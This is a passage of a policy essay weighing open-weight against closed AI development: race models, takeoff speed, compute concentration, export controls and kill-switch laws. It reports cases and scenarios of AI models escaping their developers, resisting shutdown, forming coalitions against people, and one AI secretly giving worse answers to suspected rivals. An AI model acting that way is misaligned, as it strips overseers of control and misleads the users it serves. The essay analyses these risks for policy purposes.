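In this model each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, and published safety methods could shrink that loss. If each unit of safety reduces capability by only *k* units, repeating the derivation with the score *c* − *ks* gives a safety level of *D*/(*ke*). With *e* = 1 and a margin of 0.1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.2, and cutting *k* to 0.1 allows complete safety. If publishing a whole design cuts the margin from 0.5 to 0.1, *k* has to fall from 1 to 0.2 just to leave the leader as safe as it was. A developer that publishes only its safety methods lowers *k* and keeps its margin.

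Bostrom gave two reasons why outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capability. Developers can easily fool themselves about how safe a system is, because they get much less feedback on safety than on performance. Safety is also a public good, so outsiders without a stake in the company may be more willing to work on it than insiders.

Enmity matters as much as the leader's margin. Halving *e* doubles the leader's safety, just as halving the cost of safety does. Publication would lower *e* if it convinced rivals that they would share the benefits whoever won. Openness could therefore make the race safer if it reduced enmity faster than it reduced the margin, but nobody has measured either effect.

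The model also assumes that the first AI decides everything, that every team judges its own risk correctly, and that no government or agreement restrains anyone. The race is less dangerous if the first AI doesn't decide everything, because a team that comes second still has something to gain. It is probably more dangerous if teams can misjudge their own risk, since a team that underestimates the risk will take fewer precautions than it means to.

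There is some experimental evidence that a competing team adds pressure to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game in which unsafe development was faster. Players who had fallen behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A game is very different from a company board deciding whether to release a product. The result also complicates the case against openness, because a developer that can catch up by downloading a rival's work has less need to catch up by taking risks.

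### Publishing everything at once

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached the opposite conclusion from Bostrom about a fully open race. Gan, an economist, modelled the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the companies share.

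In Gan's main scenario, three companies are racing, and each will delay another month only if that removes at least 8.3 points of cumulative risk. Under a rule binding all three, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it removed at least 0.25 points. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, and the rest from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
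|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies under a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, when speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule with no such limit | 69 months | 6% |

If every company publishes each discovery immediately, none can get ahead by moving faster. Each discovery also speeds up everyone's progress and raises the risk for all, so a company that pushes forward bears the full danger of doing so. Gan showed that the companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table is useful for comparing arrangements but not as a forecast.

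Gan disagrees with Armstrong's group about what happens in a tie. In *Racing to the Precipice* a tie is the worst case, because the slightest cut in safety wins the race. In Gan's open race the tie can't be broken, so a developer gains nothing by cutting safety. Which result applies depends on whether a developer can turn shared knowledge into a private lead. With present technology it can, because developers own different amounts of compute, and a company can use everyone's published findings to train a larger model. Gan adds that the result weakens if companies publish late, keep some research private, or face foreign rivals who read everything. Kimi K3's developer published finished weights but withheld parts of the training process, which is far from Gan's ideal.

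### Agreeing to slow down

If publication doesn't end the race, developers could agree to slow down together. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Fortune). Gan's analysis suggests that mandatory rules matter more. If every company slowed to the pace a common rule would set, each would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary pledge wouldn't last. One company slowing down alone would also achieve much less than a rule that binds them all.

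Later that month the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, though audits could still make companies more careful. He calculated that forcing every company to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent would cut the risk from 75 to about 54 per cent, and by more if the companies did not respond by racing faster.

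A binding rule also requires a way to detect violations. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that keep their newest systems private for some time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting. The finding that information increases danger comes from a model without an agreement, where knowing that a rival is close gives a company a reason to cut corners. Under an agreement, the same knowledge lets each company see that the others are complying. Companies can disclose what their systems can do without publishing the weights.

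Countries might sometimes stop racing out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium, with the chance of winning depending partly on luck. If the countries are evenly matched and both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The table uses the model's formulas and the paper's assumed safety level of 0.85 for racing.

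| Uncertainty about the technology (σ) | Chance of winning for a country that races while the other pauses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 82% |

Countries are strongly tempted to race when effort reliably produces a lead. If the outcome depends largely on luck, racing gains little, and a country might reasonably prefer to avoid the extra risk of a disaster. Publishing algorithms probably both strengthens and weakens the incentive to race, because it reduces the role of luck in who makes a discovery but also makes any lead based on that discovery harder to keep.

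Open-weight models also make a pause among the leading companies harder, because it would have to cover the developers of open models, many of whom are in China. Open models are now about six months behind closed ones, so if only the closed developers stopped for Bostrom's six months of extra safety work, the open models would roughly catch up. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't ...*, an online essay that criticises such forecasts for leaving out open models, argues that a slowdown also gives people more time to misuse the models already available, while delaying better AI that could help defend against that misuse.

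### Whether machines will improve in a sudden leap

The argument about racing matters most if the last stage of AI development is short. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) centres on that possibility. He imagined scientists of the 1920s who worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. The most common mistake in making the bomb destroys half the planet, and somebody makes that mistake within a week.

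Alexander thought the main danger was carelessness. If a careful developer publishes a working design and then begins testing it, someone else will use it without testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it is used. He accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. In that case many people will have similar AIs, and the main question is who controls them.

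His reasons for expecting a hard takeoff came largely from evolution. Getting from cows to early humans with spears took about twenty million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. He suspected that most of the difference between chimpanzees and people came from simple changes such as a bigger brain, whose size is limited by the birth canal. Computers have no such limit, so once researchers had the basic principles, they might reach human intelligence by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many again. Researchers testing an AI as clever as a cow would then learn little about how it would behave a few weeks later, when it had many more ways to cause harm.

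OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shared part of this worry. In an email from early 2016, quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that in a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. Bostrom considered a similar policy, observing that anything published long before the final stage will have spread by then anyway, so early openness need not make the race closer.

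Hibbard replied to Alexander in March 2016 that a fast takeoff was unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and the winner of the race to already use those resources fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden increase in either hardware or efficiency. He also argued that intelligence depends on knowledge, which an AI can gain only as fast as it can interact with the world. Finally, he noted that across mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of ten thousand, the number of steps needed to get from one part of the brain to another stays at about 2.6, because larger brains have more connections per neuron. If artificial minds follow the same rule, each added neuron will require more and more computing resources.

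Goertzel sided with Hibbard in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben. He thought secrecy made sense if AGI depended on one simple trick and a trustworthy group held it. But if AGI came from many parts that took years to combine, company secrets would leak through staff turnover, and a large community would have much to contribute.

By late 2026, both positions had proved partly right. Hibbard was right about compute, and Alexander said in 2026 that this is why he fears openness less than he once did. Hibbard's doubts about growth have held up less well. Kimi K3 has almost 1,900 times as many parameters as GPT-2 had in 2019, and models have also become far more efficient. Increasing the number of parameters did help, though it took years and huge sums of money.

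Alexander's test for a hard takeoff was whether an AI as clever as a cow on 1 January had, by 1 February, proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of it he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which computers check every step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

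AI progress that looks gradual overall can still be sudden in a particular field. AI did not go from the level of a cow to that of a mathematician in a month, and no ring around the sun has followed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's models had proved a weaker version in October, and AI had solved hundreds of other open problems since September. But the proof surprised forecasters, who a week earlier had still expected it in 2035, according to Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog.

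Hibbard's argument that slow experience limits learning doesn't hold for mathematics, because an AI can check a proof without any contact with the physical world. Yudkowsky thinks the methods that work in mathematics will also work on anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that an AI that solves the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

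AI's part in AI research is more direct evidence. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November it reported that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. Doubling in seven months is fast, and it counts against the years or decades that Hibbard allowed in 2008 for the step beyond human level. But agents that fail more than half of these tasks still depend on people, and short tasks leave out much of a researcher's work, such as choosing what to study.

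The speed of this last stage also determines how much protection open models' capability lag gives. Astral Codex Ten estimates the lag at about six months and reasons that, if companies align their closed models, those models will have that long to warn people about dangerous open models and prepare for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in a reply to the essay on open models that in an intelligence explosion, a lag of even a year would make open models irrelevant next to an army of superintelligent machines.

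In the 18-month scenario from Gan's equations, progress accelerates so much that a developer six months behind would be less than a third of the way through when the leader finished. That lead helps if the leader's machines are safe and their owners trustworthy, but it gives no protection if the leader has lost control of the machines.

### Many AIs as checks on one another

Altman defended OpenAI's plan in 2015 by saying that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". The same reasoning could apply to an AI that nobody controls. If one of hundreds of equally strong AIs went wrong, the others would oppose it.

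Hibbard predicted dominance by a few large AIs rather than this balance, because an AI that earns money can buy more computing power, become more intelligent, and earn more.

Bostrom doubted that the balance would protect people even if it did arise. Competition among people throughout prehistory did little for other human species. Simple trading programs that were not designed to cause trouble have already contributed to a sudden stock market crash by interacting with one another. Stronger AIs might also form coalitions. Bostrom compared people in such a world to small principalities in seventeenth-century Europe, which could hope for safety only by siding with a powerful state that happened to win.

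He also pointed out that open development makes AIs more alike, since developers can build on the same code. Suppose that any design has a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that turns it against people, and that five AIs monitor one another.

| How the five AIs arise | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that a majority are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent designs | 41% | 0.9% |
| Five versions of one published model | 10% | 10% |

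If the sound AIs can always restrain a flawed one, several independent designs are much safer than one. But if one flawed AI can do irreparable harm before the others react, as an AI that made a contagious virus might, five different designs make disaster about four times as likely as one. Having many AIs is therefore safer only if their designs are diverse and defenders have the advantage. Publishing models tends to reduce diversity, because so many products now descend from a few open base models.

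Bostrom considered how AIs with different goals, none strong enough to take over, might compete to offer people good terms, as companies do. He noted that a single developer could balance the AIs' strength more easily than many developers could, but would have little reason to give any of them goals other than its own. He also thought this would need a state strong enough to enforce the law on all of them. It is unclear how people would keep such a state in charge of machines more intelligent than themselves.

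### Switching off a published model

The developer of a closed model can shut down its own servers if the model goes wrong. This works only if someone notices in time and the model has not copied itself elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety headlined one issue of its newsletter *AISN #78: Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, so closed development doesn't guarantee containment.

Shutting down a published model everywhere would require everyone with a copy to agree, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are. To escape, a closed model would have to get its weights out of the company, whereas a published model's weights are already on many computers. Hardware costs limit how many copies of the largest models can run, but only until smaller models become as capable.

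Some owners may not want to stop a misbehaving copy. The essay on open models predicts that people will deliberately hand control to their AI agents, or run them without safeguards in financial markets and cyberattacks. It also raises the question of why, if companies fear losing control of a frontier model one year, an open model with the same abilities would not be frightening the next. Kokotajlo's answer is that much stronger AI systems would by then be guarding against it. But in one storyline of *AI 2027*, the leading company loses control of its own AI systems, so there would be no such guards.

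A later essay in the same series, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, makes the related criticism that most of the defences Anthropic's chief executive has proposed assume bad actors cannot get the weights.

Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai, took a different view in November 2026. Their risk framework leaves out loss of control because they found "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promised to add it if such evidence appears.

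This is a fair description of the record so far. The best-documented case of an AI going beyond what its operators intended, the break-in at Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's own testing. Nobody has shown that a published model escaped its owner's control and did comparable damage. Z.ai publishes its models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Concordia AI does not sell any models.

The absence of evidence is only weakly reassuring, however, because people who run their own copies have no duty to report what happens, and current models may not be capable enough for the difference to show. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that fine-tuning can erode safety training and that a base model's flaws can spread to everything built on it. They class these as accident risks, but both would also make it harder to stop an AI that was working against people.

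Suppose that one model in a hundred has dangerous aims that would normally appear only after release, and that a closed developer notices and shuts it down in time in four cases out of five. The risk from a closed model is then 1 in 500. If nobody can shut down a published model, its risk is 1 in 100, and outside examination before release would have to catch four out of five dangerous models to reduce it to 1 in 500. The closed developer's advantage shrinks if it notices fewer dangerous models, and disappears if a superintelligent machine could prevent its own shutdown. Then neither kind of developer could correct a mistake after switching the machine on, and safety would depend on what people found beforehand.

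For machines that people can still stop, delaying publication by some months helps here too, because the developer can recall a model if faults show up while it is still a closed service. The delay would also keep the developer ahead of its rivals, and Armstrong's group found that a developer needs such a lead to be able to take precautions. A long delay, however, would give up much of the openness that Hibbard wanted.

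## Power in few hands or many

While a developer tests an AI system for faults before release, nobody else can use it. With present models this is mainly a commercial advantage. With a superintelligent system it could be enough to take over a country, which is the strongest reason for making the design public. Hibbard argued in 2008 that people should guard against a small group using AI to rule everyone else, as well as against the danger they usually picture, a conflict between AI and humanity.

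Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to collect their taxes and workers to keep producing, and any of these groups can bring down a government by refusing. If machines do every job better than people, which is Hibbard's second premise, their owners no longer need this cooperation, and a general strike would not hurt them. The models of late 2026 are far from able to do this, but a ruler who could replace only police, censors and propagandists would already have much less reason for restraint.

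### Why secrecy about weapons is a poor model

Governments have kept the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret. Hibbard accepted that this secrecy has arguably benefited humanity, but he gave a four-step argument that AI is different.

1. These weapons only kill and harm.
2. Using them would cost their owners productive capacity and legitimacy.
3. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would become more powerful.
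4. The owners of AI can use it to stop other people from developing AI, which is much less true of weapons.

The first step leaves out threats, since a government can gain a lot from a bomb without exploding it. Even so, the history of the bomb fits Hibbard's conclusion fairly well. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that position to rule the world. Unlike a bomb, though, a superintelligent machine might be able to govern a city as well as destroy it.

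The second step holds for a government that would be bombing its own people or its trading partners. It is weaker when the target is an enemy, as the United States lost none of its own factories when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 1949 the fear of retaliation has probably done more to prevent nuclear attacks, and that fear requires more than one country to have the bomb. This supports the case against a monopoly on AI, but it doesn't show that everyone should have AI, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and few people would feel safer if ninety did. Secrecy was also never the only barrier to making a bomb, which takes enriched uranium or plutonium from plants that are expensive and hard to hide. A model's weights cost almost nothing to copy, so computers are AI's closest equivalent to those plants.

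Hibbard's third step assumes that the elite controls its machine. An elite that has not solved the control problem may gain nothing by using the machine, though it might not find that out in time. The step also fails for present AI, because the companies that build it depend on chip factories, power stations, staff and customers, and would put them all at risk by trying to seize power. The step becomes more plausible as machines take over the work of the people who could refuse to cooperate.

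A mild example of the fourth step occurred in 2026. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that let its AI silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. A company can hinder its rivals this way only if they use its model, but a superintelligent machine might find ways to sabotage rivals that don't use it.

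The four steps together give good reason to distrust a secret monopoly. But they do not show that publishing the AI would prevent a monopoly, because whoever owned the most computers could use the published AI against everyone else.

### Musk, Alexander and Zuckerberg on spreading AI

Musk claimed in 2015 that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have an AI superpower. This does not follow, because everyone can have some AI power while a few have far more, as with money. His co-founder Sutskever soon gave the "open" in OpenAI's name a narrower meaning. In a 2016 email that Willison quotes, he wrote that it meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment. People who benefit from an AI without having a copy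 of it depend on its owner's continued goodwill.

Scott Alexander made this dependence the main argument for open weights. In his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that only an open-weight model can truly be its user's property. People can use a closed model only for as long as the company allows, and under the company's rules. If AI becomes central to life, he thought, open weights could make the difference between people being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". A yeoman was a small farmer who owned his land, while a serf worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. Alexander thought there might be other ways for people to stay free, but that they were fewer and harder.

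In August 2026, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, published the fullest recent version of the argument for spreading superintelligence widely, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that people's values conflict, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values first and could not be benevolent to everyone. He concluded that safety has to come from a balance of power. For example, he argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but he expected courts to be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applied the same reasoning to hacking and business, and said the most dangerous scenario was for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

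The lawyer example works partly because a court already has a judge and rules that bind both sides. Only a strong enough government could enforce such rules between a company with superintelligent machines and a public that wants to restrain it. Windows on Theory's essay *All Watched Over* (2026) agrees that no party, including AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. But it credits the survival of American democracy to checks and balances. Those institutions could also restrain a handful of closed companies, as long as the companies had not become stronger than them.

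Zuckerberg wanted the police and the military to have more compute than criminals and, in some cases, more advanced models. He also wanted leading laboratories to give the government partly trained versions of new models. He recognised that a government might abuse these advantages. As his main safeguards, he proposed that governments restrict people's use of AI only when truly necessary and that people have a private mode that not even Meta can see into. Private conversations would make surveillance harder, but the government would still have the most compute and the earliest access to new models.

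He was more cautious about biology but did not exempt it from wide distribution. He asked for "additional humility" because there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is. He wanted laboratories to keep reducing the biological risks of their models, and governments to control harmful materials and approve new treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, which means waiting for evidence in the field where delay could do the most harm.

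Most of what Zuckerberg promised to distribute is a service. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional compute, so people who could pay more would get more. In Alexander's terms, these users would still be on someone else's land. Meta's record on releasing weights is also uneven. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg had warned Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced, and the 2026 essay promised that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer and would soon open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and describes them as the largest American open-source models. Meta loses less by publishing its models than a leading company would, because it has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Fortune, 2026).

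Zuckerberg also described how the balance could fail. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he wrote, a laboratory that doesn't give them a lot of compute to do so will fall behind. He imagined a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. With that gain, a company with 1 per cent of the world's compute would have slightly more effective compute than everyone else combined. He proposed that companies that share his aims build enough compute to keep up with self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. Nothing would require them to do this, and by his own reasoning a company that used less of its compute for customers would improve faster.

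Publishing the method would be a more direct remedy. If every laboratory learned how to make the hundredfold improvement at the same time, each would gain equally and the discoverer would lose its advantage. Publishing algorithms can prevent a monopoly that rests on one discovery, but not one that rests on control of computers.

### The same software on different amounts of compute

Bostrom thought that sharing AI algorithms would tend to give the most influence over the future to those who are already rich or powerful, because money can buy compute and governments can partly control it. Some people might prefer that to rule by whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough. He also thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to own most of the world's computers.

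His conclusion reverses if computers are plentiful and only one last idea is missing. Suppose that one laboratory has 100 researchers and ten smaller groups have ten each. When nobody publishes, each group has to make every discovery itself, which gives large groups a disproportionate advantage. If a group's chance of winning rises with the square of its size, the large laboratory wins 91 per cent of the time. When everyone publishes, the winner is whoever adds the last idea to a shared stock, so a group's chance is roughly proportional to its size, and one of the ten-person groups wins half the time. Openness therefore raises the chance of rule by ten people from 9 to 50 per cent if the last idea gives its discoverers control of the world.

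So far, hardware has been the tighter limit. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It compares chips by their peak speed, which only approximates how useful they are. Bostrom was right that no single company would own most of the compute, but his description of it as fairly widely distributed, including between countries, does not fit this estimate.

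An example shows what the same model is worth to two very different owners. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Suppose a university has a thousandth as much, or about 1,740 chips and $50 million a year, and both download a model as large as Kimi K3, which needs about 16 chips for each running copy. Suppose also that each copy can hold 50 conversations at once.

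| | Company with 1.74 million chips | University with 1,740 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model running at once | 109,000 | 109 |
| Time to search a million programs for security flaws, at one hour per copy for each program | 9 hours | 382 days |
| Time to hold a ten-minute conversation with each of 50 million voters | 1.5 hours | 64 days |

On a single hard question, the gap is much smaller. The philosopher Toby Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving an AI model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute in training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that spending ten times as much compute on an answer improves it about as much as spending 3 to 10 times as much on training. Together, these figures imply that a thousand times the compute per answer would cut the error by about 15 to 29 per cent. This is only a rough guide,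 because the training rule describes errors in predicting text, and the gains from running a model longer often level off. Ord adds that extra compute helps most on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, so the company's advantage would be larger there.

Published weights therefore help the university find things out more than they help it act on a large scale. Ruling a population is mostly large-scale work, since it means watching, persuading and policing millions of people. But publication still limits the company's power, because without it the university would have only the access the company chose to sell.

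The university could also rent chips from a cloud company. It would again depend on a supplier, but with a published model it could move to another cloud company if the first raised its prices or objected to the work. Even leading developers rent most of their chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI mainly uses chips owned by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly uses chips owned by Amazon and Google. Data centre owners may therefore have power over AI developers.

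In his 2016 reply to Alexander, Hibbard predicted that a few large AIs would dominate, and the growth of compute so far fits that prediction. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected that the leading laboratories might have a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. It also noted that a lot of existing compute was still outside those laboratories. Once their share is large enough, their growth will depend on how fast the whole industry makes chips.

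Hibbard wanted public opinion to be strong enough to put those few AIs under proper oversight and to keep their makers honest. Unequal compute is therefore a smaller problem for his argument than for Musk's or Zuckerberg's, but his depends on outsiders who can understand the AIs and a government willing and able to act on what they find.

### Governments and companies as builders

Hibbard's 2008 forecast that democratic governments would have more resources than any other builder was still reasonable for AI computing a decade later. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector had 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2019, when government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading machines, such as the American supercomputer Summit. By 2025 the private share was 80 per cent, because private capacity had grown by a factor of 2.7 a year and public capacity by a factor of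 1.8.

The rest belongs to the public sectors of all countries combined, so democratic governments have less than a fifth. Projects supported by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up about 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI found that companies appear to own most of them. All five frontier developers whose compute Epoch tracks are private companies or divisions of them.

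Governments could still outspend these companies. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's yearly capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion, while the American federal government alone spends about $7 trillion a year. Hibbard was right about governments' resources but misjudged how they would use them. His hope that benign builders would win now depends on companies, which have their own reasons for not publishing.

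A government could also take over a company that was already ahead. Bostrom thought openness about what AI systems can do would make this easier, because officials could see when and where to step in. He thought openness about code and scientific results would make it harder, because development would spread across many organisations and countries. Publishing the whole design, as Hibbard wanted, could therefore weaken government, the institution he expected to use it.

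Some public money goes into open models. K2-Horizon, the most fully open of the strong recent models, comes from a university founded by the government of Abu Dhabi, which is not a democracy. Konwinski proposes a research commons that would combine public and charitable funds with frontier-scale compute, so that scientists could work on the strongest systems without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes it would explore approaches they overlook. It might also train people to advise governments independently, as Hibbard's kind of oversight requires.

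### Depending on a publisher abroad

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, so they will adapt open models built by others. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have built more than 200,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. Downloads show which models developers turn to first, but not how many products depend on them.

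In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that could affect this supply. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed the size threshold, and that none is estimated to have reached the training threshold. The size threshold would cover more models over time, since Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

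China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences in cases involving open-source development, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The controls were still a proposal in early December, but exporters have had to register since 16 October. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly within a week. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the flow of models, but was not doing so.

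Under the draft, foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an app or online service, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. If the government stopped granting licences, foreigners could still use the strongest Chinese models online but could no longer get their own copies of new ones.

A publisher can also stop releasing weights without any order from the state. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. Relying on American publishers would not remove the risk, as Meta's hesitation over open releases in 2025 shows.

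A downloaded model keeps working after its publisher stops releasing models, whereas a closed service can end the same day. The owner of the copy does, however, get no newer versions. If everyone stopped publishing now and closed models kept improving at the same rate, a six-month lag between open and closed models would grow to eighteen months within a year. Owners could fine-tune the models they had, but they would need a training recipe and a lot of compute to build something better. A full release such as K2-Horizon supplies the recipe. A country that wants to limit its dependence can keep copies of models from several countries and pay for enough compute, with allies if necessary, to continue developing one of them.

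The Chinese government also has reasons to let companies keep publishing their models. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust and users around the world, and Just Security expects the country whose models others build on to gain lasting influence over security and technical standards. China would lose much of this if publication stopped completely. Withholding only the strongest models, as Alibaba has done with its latest flagship, would preserve more of it. Foreign users would still have open models, but the companies that made them and the government that licenses those companies would have better ones.

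## Laws on releasing models

Governments can regulate an open model when a developer trains it, when the developer decides to publish it, when other companies host it, when somebody changes it, and when somebody uses it. China's proposed export licences apply to the decision to publish.

| Point | Whom a government can hold responsible | Example of a rule | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
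| Training | The developer, and whoever supplies its computers | A limit on how fast a developer's models may improve | Too late for this model, but still applies to the next |
| Publication | The developer | Government approval before release | Too late |
| Hosting | Sites that store the weights, and cloud companies that run them | A duty to remove versions without safeguards | Works for those companies' copies |
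| Changing | Whoever fine-tunes the model | Responsibility for the changed version | Works if that person is known |
| Use | The user | Criminal law, or a hospital's duties to its patients | Works if the police can find the user |

Before publication, a government deals with one company that holds every copy. Afterwards it has to deal with everyone who kept one.

### Rules that assume a service

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the department had sent the same order to an American company that had already published its models'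 weights, the company could have taken down its download page, but people who already had the weights could have kept using them.

The AI Kill Switch Act would also have limited effect on open models. The bill, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Ted Lieu's office in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, Broadband Breakfast reports in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that gives its model's weights away might never earn that much from the model, in which case the bill would not cover it. A cloud company that earned that much by hosting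 somebody else's open model might be covered, but it could shut down only its own copies. Companies would face fines of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but a publisher would still be unable to recall files that other people had downloaded.

Incident reporting depends on developers being able to see what happens to their models. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill, counted unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, as a critical safety incident. Once a developer lets everyone download and change the weights, there is no unauthorised access to report. The developer learns of harm done with a copy only if somebody tells it.

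Tse and colleagues identified which measures in an earlier safety framework for AI developers stop working once a model is released. These include the customer checks and filters used by closed services, and labels on AI-generated text and images, since a user can run the model without the labelling software or retrain it not to add labels. As partial substitutes, they suggest monitoring how people misuse similar closed services and scanning the modified versions that people post publicly. These methods can reveal a kind of misuse, but not who is doing it on a private machine.

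### The law in December 2026

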